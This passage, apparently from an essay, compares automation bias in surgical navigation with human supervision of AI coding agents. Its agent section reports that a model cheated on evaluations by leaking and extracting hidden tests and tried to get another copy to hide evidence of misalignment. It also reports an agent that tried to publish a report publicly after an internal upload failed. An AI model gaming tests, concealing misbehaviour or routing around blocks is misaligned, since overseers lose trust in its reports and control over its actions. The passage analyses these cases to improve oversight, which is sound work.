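The check also has to suit the fault:

- Comparing the depth graphic with the crosshairs will catch a graphic that the software has drawn wrongly. Both readings depend on the same registration, though, so they can agree perfectly while both are 4 mm off.
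- Touching a landmark on the skull can reveal that the patient moved during automatic registration.
- Touching a landmark with the standard pointer won't reveal that a different instrument is longer than the software assumes. The surgeon has to touch it with the instrument that is about to go into the patient.

Medtronic's advice to use a mechanical depth stop on the biopsy needle is better than an instruction to look carefully, because the stop limits how far the needle goes even if nobody notices that the graphic is wrong. But like a drill that stops itself, it does not protect against a bad registration.

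A good label would specify the landmark and instrument to use for the check and the largest acceptable error, and would require another check after steps that often disturb the alignment. The instruction to "visually confirm accuracy" leaves these decisions to the surgeon. It may also make the surgeon easier to blame, because any injury under wrong guidance can be described as a failure to confirm.

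### Can "user error" be told apart from automation bias?

Usually not from the report alone. Consider an invented report that reads, in full, "Navigation inaccurate, screw misplaced, no device fault found, user error." Any of these could have happened:

| What happened | Automation bias? |
|---|---|
| A landmark was within reach, but the surgeon relied on the screen and didn't touch it | Yes |
| The bone felt wrong, and the surgeon followed the screen anyway | Yes |
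| A technician selected the wrong instrument in the software, and the surgeon didn't test it on a landmark | Not for the technician, but yes for the surgeon if the screen took the place of the test |
| The vertebra moved under the drill just after a successful check, with no sign that it had | No |

The person who writes the report may also have a reason to favor one explanation. A manufacturer investigating its own product would rather find user error, and a surgeon who may face a lawsuit would rather find a device fault.

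The FDA received at least 16 reports that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic attributed some of these incidents to "user confusion". It later told Reuters that the device had missed only one event and that some of the incidents came from problems with how the data was displayed. A badly designed display can confuse its users, so the same incident could reasonably be classified as user confusion or as a display problem.

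To identify automation bias, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed, what else the surgeon could see or feel, and when the team last checked a landmark. Navigation systems could save much of this automatically by recording the screen and the instrument's position alongside the endoscope or microscope video. Investigators would still need the surgeon's account, because a recording can't capture how the bone felt or whether the surgeon noticed a mismatch and explained it away. They should ask for that account early, before the surgeon learns what the device's logs contain.

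## What does wrong surgical guidance teach about supervising AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks while a person approves or reviews its work. Most evidence on supervising agents comes from programming, where an agent can edit files, run commands and submit finished code. The person may approve each command before it runs, review the finished code, or both.

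The surgical record suggests that a "human in the loop" prevents errors only if that person has evidence independent of the system, time to use it and the ability to stop. A surgeon who can pause to check the guidance against an anatomical landmark has all three. The volunteers who judged X-ray overlays at Johns Hopkins could take their time and reject any registration, but they had no evidence beyond the overlay and accepted many registrations that were wrong.

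This lesson applies to agents only if their supervision fails in similar ways. Three parallels seem plausible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### A good score can mislead

A small fiducial registration error (FRE) doesn't mean that the display is accurate at the surgical target. Similarly, an agent's score reflects only what the test measured, and the agent can raise it without doing the task.

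METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calls this cheating and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

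The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The three estimates come from the same test runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

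Test scores aren't an exact parallel to FRE, because they usually give some information about an agent's work, whereas FRE gives none about the error at the target when registration errors are random. Surgeons can guard against wrong guidance by checking the display against a landmark that the software did not use for registration. The navigation system can't detect in advance which landmark the surgeon will touch and adjust itself to match there. The equivalent for an agent is a hidden test, but cheating undermines this check, as when GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to get at hidden tests.

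### Acting on old information

A scan taken before surgery goes out of date when the brain moves, but the display looks the same as before. An agent can have the same problem if it reads some files, works for an hour while a colleague changes them, and then acts on what it read.

For example, programmers use the command "git reset --hard" to return their files to an earlier saved version, which discards any changes they haven't saved to the project's history. The command looks the same whether it will discard nothing or a day's work, so someone who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

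Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a safeguard against this. In auto mode, a second AI system screens the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The screening system now receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic evidently thought the risk worth guarding against, but it doesn't report how often agents destroy work this way. The parallel is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it matters.

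Getting up-to-date information is also much easier for agents than for surgeons. A new MRI during surgery needs a specially equipped operating room, while an agent can reread a file in a fraction of a second, just before any step it can't undo. Rereading won't help if the instructions themselves are out of date, for instance because the team dropped the plan without telling the agent.

### Approving one request after another

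Surgeons learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Users of AI agents could learn to ignore approval requests in the same way, because most requests concern routine commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. A careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point turned on a mode that bypasses the requests or turned off approval requests for shell commands.

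Anthropic also ran the kind of experiment that is missing for surgical navigation. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

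Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day, 20 days a month, and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. At the testers' average rate, the developer would catch one dangerous command about every seven months, too seldom for reading the requests to feel worthwhile.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little reason to worry about the consequences, so people might do better in real work. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), but the article doesn't say how many safe commands it would have blocked in the study.

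The published figures do show how much the testers would have added to the automatic check:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5.2% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. Some harmful commands may have been hard for both to recognize, much as a scarred gallbladder might mislead both a surgeon and an AI.

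People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since the user may want something different. Still, the difference is a reason to ask for approval less often and at more important points, as with landmark checks after draping or before an irreversible cut.

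### When output grows faster than review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

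The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of this increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI was associated with a 1.46-fold gain. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

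| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, yet about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The company chose to rely more on automated review and automatic approval, so careless reviewing alone doesn't explain the increase. Pull requests labeled as AI-authored were also no less likely to get a human review than comparable unlabeled ones.

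Data from other projects show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points in human review between AI and non-AI pull requests, but the gap disappeared when it weighted the data by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, the review rate was only about 50% before they had agents. It then fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout.

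### Why flat revert rates don't show that review works

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly while human review became thinner. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. These figures do not establish that review was still catching the errors.

But people can only revert a change after they notice a problem. The revert rate is roughly

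$$v = d \times n \times u$$

where $d$ is the share of pull requests with a defect that gets past review, $n$ is the share of those defects that someone notices, and $u$ is the share of noticed defects that the team fixes by undoing the change instead of writing a new fix. If $d$ is 4% and the other two are 50%, the revert rate is 1%. If weaker review doubles $d$ to 8% but people notice only 25% of the defects, the rate is still 1%. This could easily happen, because people who no longer read the code are less likely to notice what is wrong with it. Surgeons' confidence that they would catch wrong navigation has the same weakness.

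The revert rate could also stay flat because the AI made fewer mistakes or the automated reviewers caught more of them, and neither would show that human review was working. A steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers who approve without reading will merge bad code along with good.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. But they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm to it.

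A company could measure its reviewers more directly by adding known defects to a sample of pull requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Before the code reached customers, the company would have to remove any defects the reviewers missed.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 effects from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that the combinations often did worse in decision-making but showed promise in creative tasks. They were also more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI.

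This standard is demanding because a person and an AI together can fail it and still do better than the person alone. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, AI advice made people more accurate, but their final decisions were still worse than the AI's alone. Similarly, someone supervising an agent can overrule correct work as well as approve bad work.

I don't think this means people should stop supervising agents that outperform them. The experiments predate today's agents, and average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A supervisor who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they prevent an agent from deleting a company's customer data. But the supervisor has to recognize that error, and the testers in Anthropic's study usually didn't.

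A later reply, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that people can't adapt how they work with AI if they have little opportunity to learn, and calls for experiments that include human learning and test its effects. This is a fair point, because a spinal surgeon who sees a CT after placing each set of screws can learn when to distrust the guidance, but someone who approves hundreds of commands may never find out which were mistakes. Repetition without that feedback doesn't seem to help, since Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on.

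### Where the comparison breaks down

Surgeons can often see or touch the anatomy, which gives them evidence independent of the navigation system. A programmer can also get independent evidence about an agent's work by reading the code or running it on new examples. The programmer has one advantage, because all of the code is available to read, while bone may hide a nerve. But the quickest evidence to check is usually the agent's own summary and test results. If the agent wrote both the program and the tests, relying on those tests is like checking a registration on the markers the software used to compute it.

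Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible, unlike a surgeon's cut. For example, a team can undo a bad change to its code. It is therefore reasonable to let agents do some work without prior approval and review it later. Publishing confidential data or deleting files that have no backup can't be undone, so a human check is most valuable before those steps.

A more important difference is that agents, unlike navigation, pursue goals and may try another route when something blocks them. A drill that stops at a border doesn't look for another way through the bone. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an agent's upload to an internal drive failed, so it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

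METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehavior. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment (behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions). METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected such behavior, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A registration error in surgery can't learn to pass the landmark check, so surgery probably makes supervision look easier than it will be for capable agents.

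A surgeon normally follows one display during one operation, while agents can produce more work than anyone could inspect. Even an attentive reviewer with good evidence may therefore leave some code unread. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. I would also have people review a random sample of those changes in depth, because otherwise nobody will know what the automated reviewers are missing.

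### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and explicitly names automation bias. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's provider must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
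- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The last two items cover the ability to stop. The first and third cover evidence only partly, because a tool for interpreting the output may add no information independent of the system. The AI explanations at Johns Hopkins, for example, made people more trusting but no more accurate. None of the five items mentions time, although oversight seems unlikely to be effective without it. The article requires an additional check only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions, including some law enforcement uses.

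The trial of physicians trained in AI literacy suggested that awareness alone is a weak remedy for automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The programming evidence supports this objection, because reviewers had three times as many pull requests to read, and knowing about automation bias would not have given them more time.

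Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that AI systems covered by the EU's medical device rules must meet the high-risk obligations by August 2, 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for AI in regulated products. The earlier deadline was August 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper.

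This could change again. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that a pending reform of medical device law could remove these devices from the AI Act's direct requirements. According to a progress report from the Council of the EU, the European Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027.

The article also covers less than its wording might suggest. It presumably doesn't cover conventional navigation systems without AI. It presumably doesn't cover most programming agents either, because the Act's high-risk categories depend largely on what a system is used for, such as hiring, credit scoring or medicine.

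*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button and that users have read a warning about automation bias. To find out whether users would stop the system in time, the regulator would need results from tests with deliberate errors, such as a shifted display in a simulated operation or a dangerous command among an agent's routine requests.
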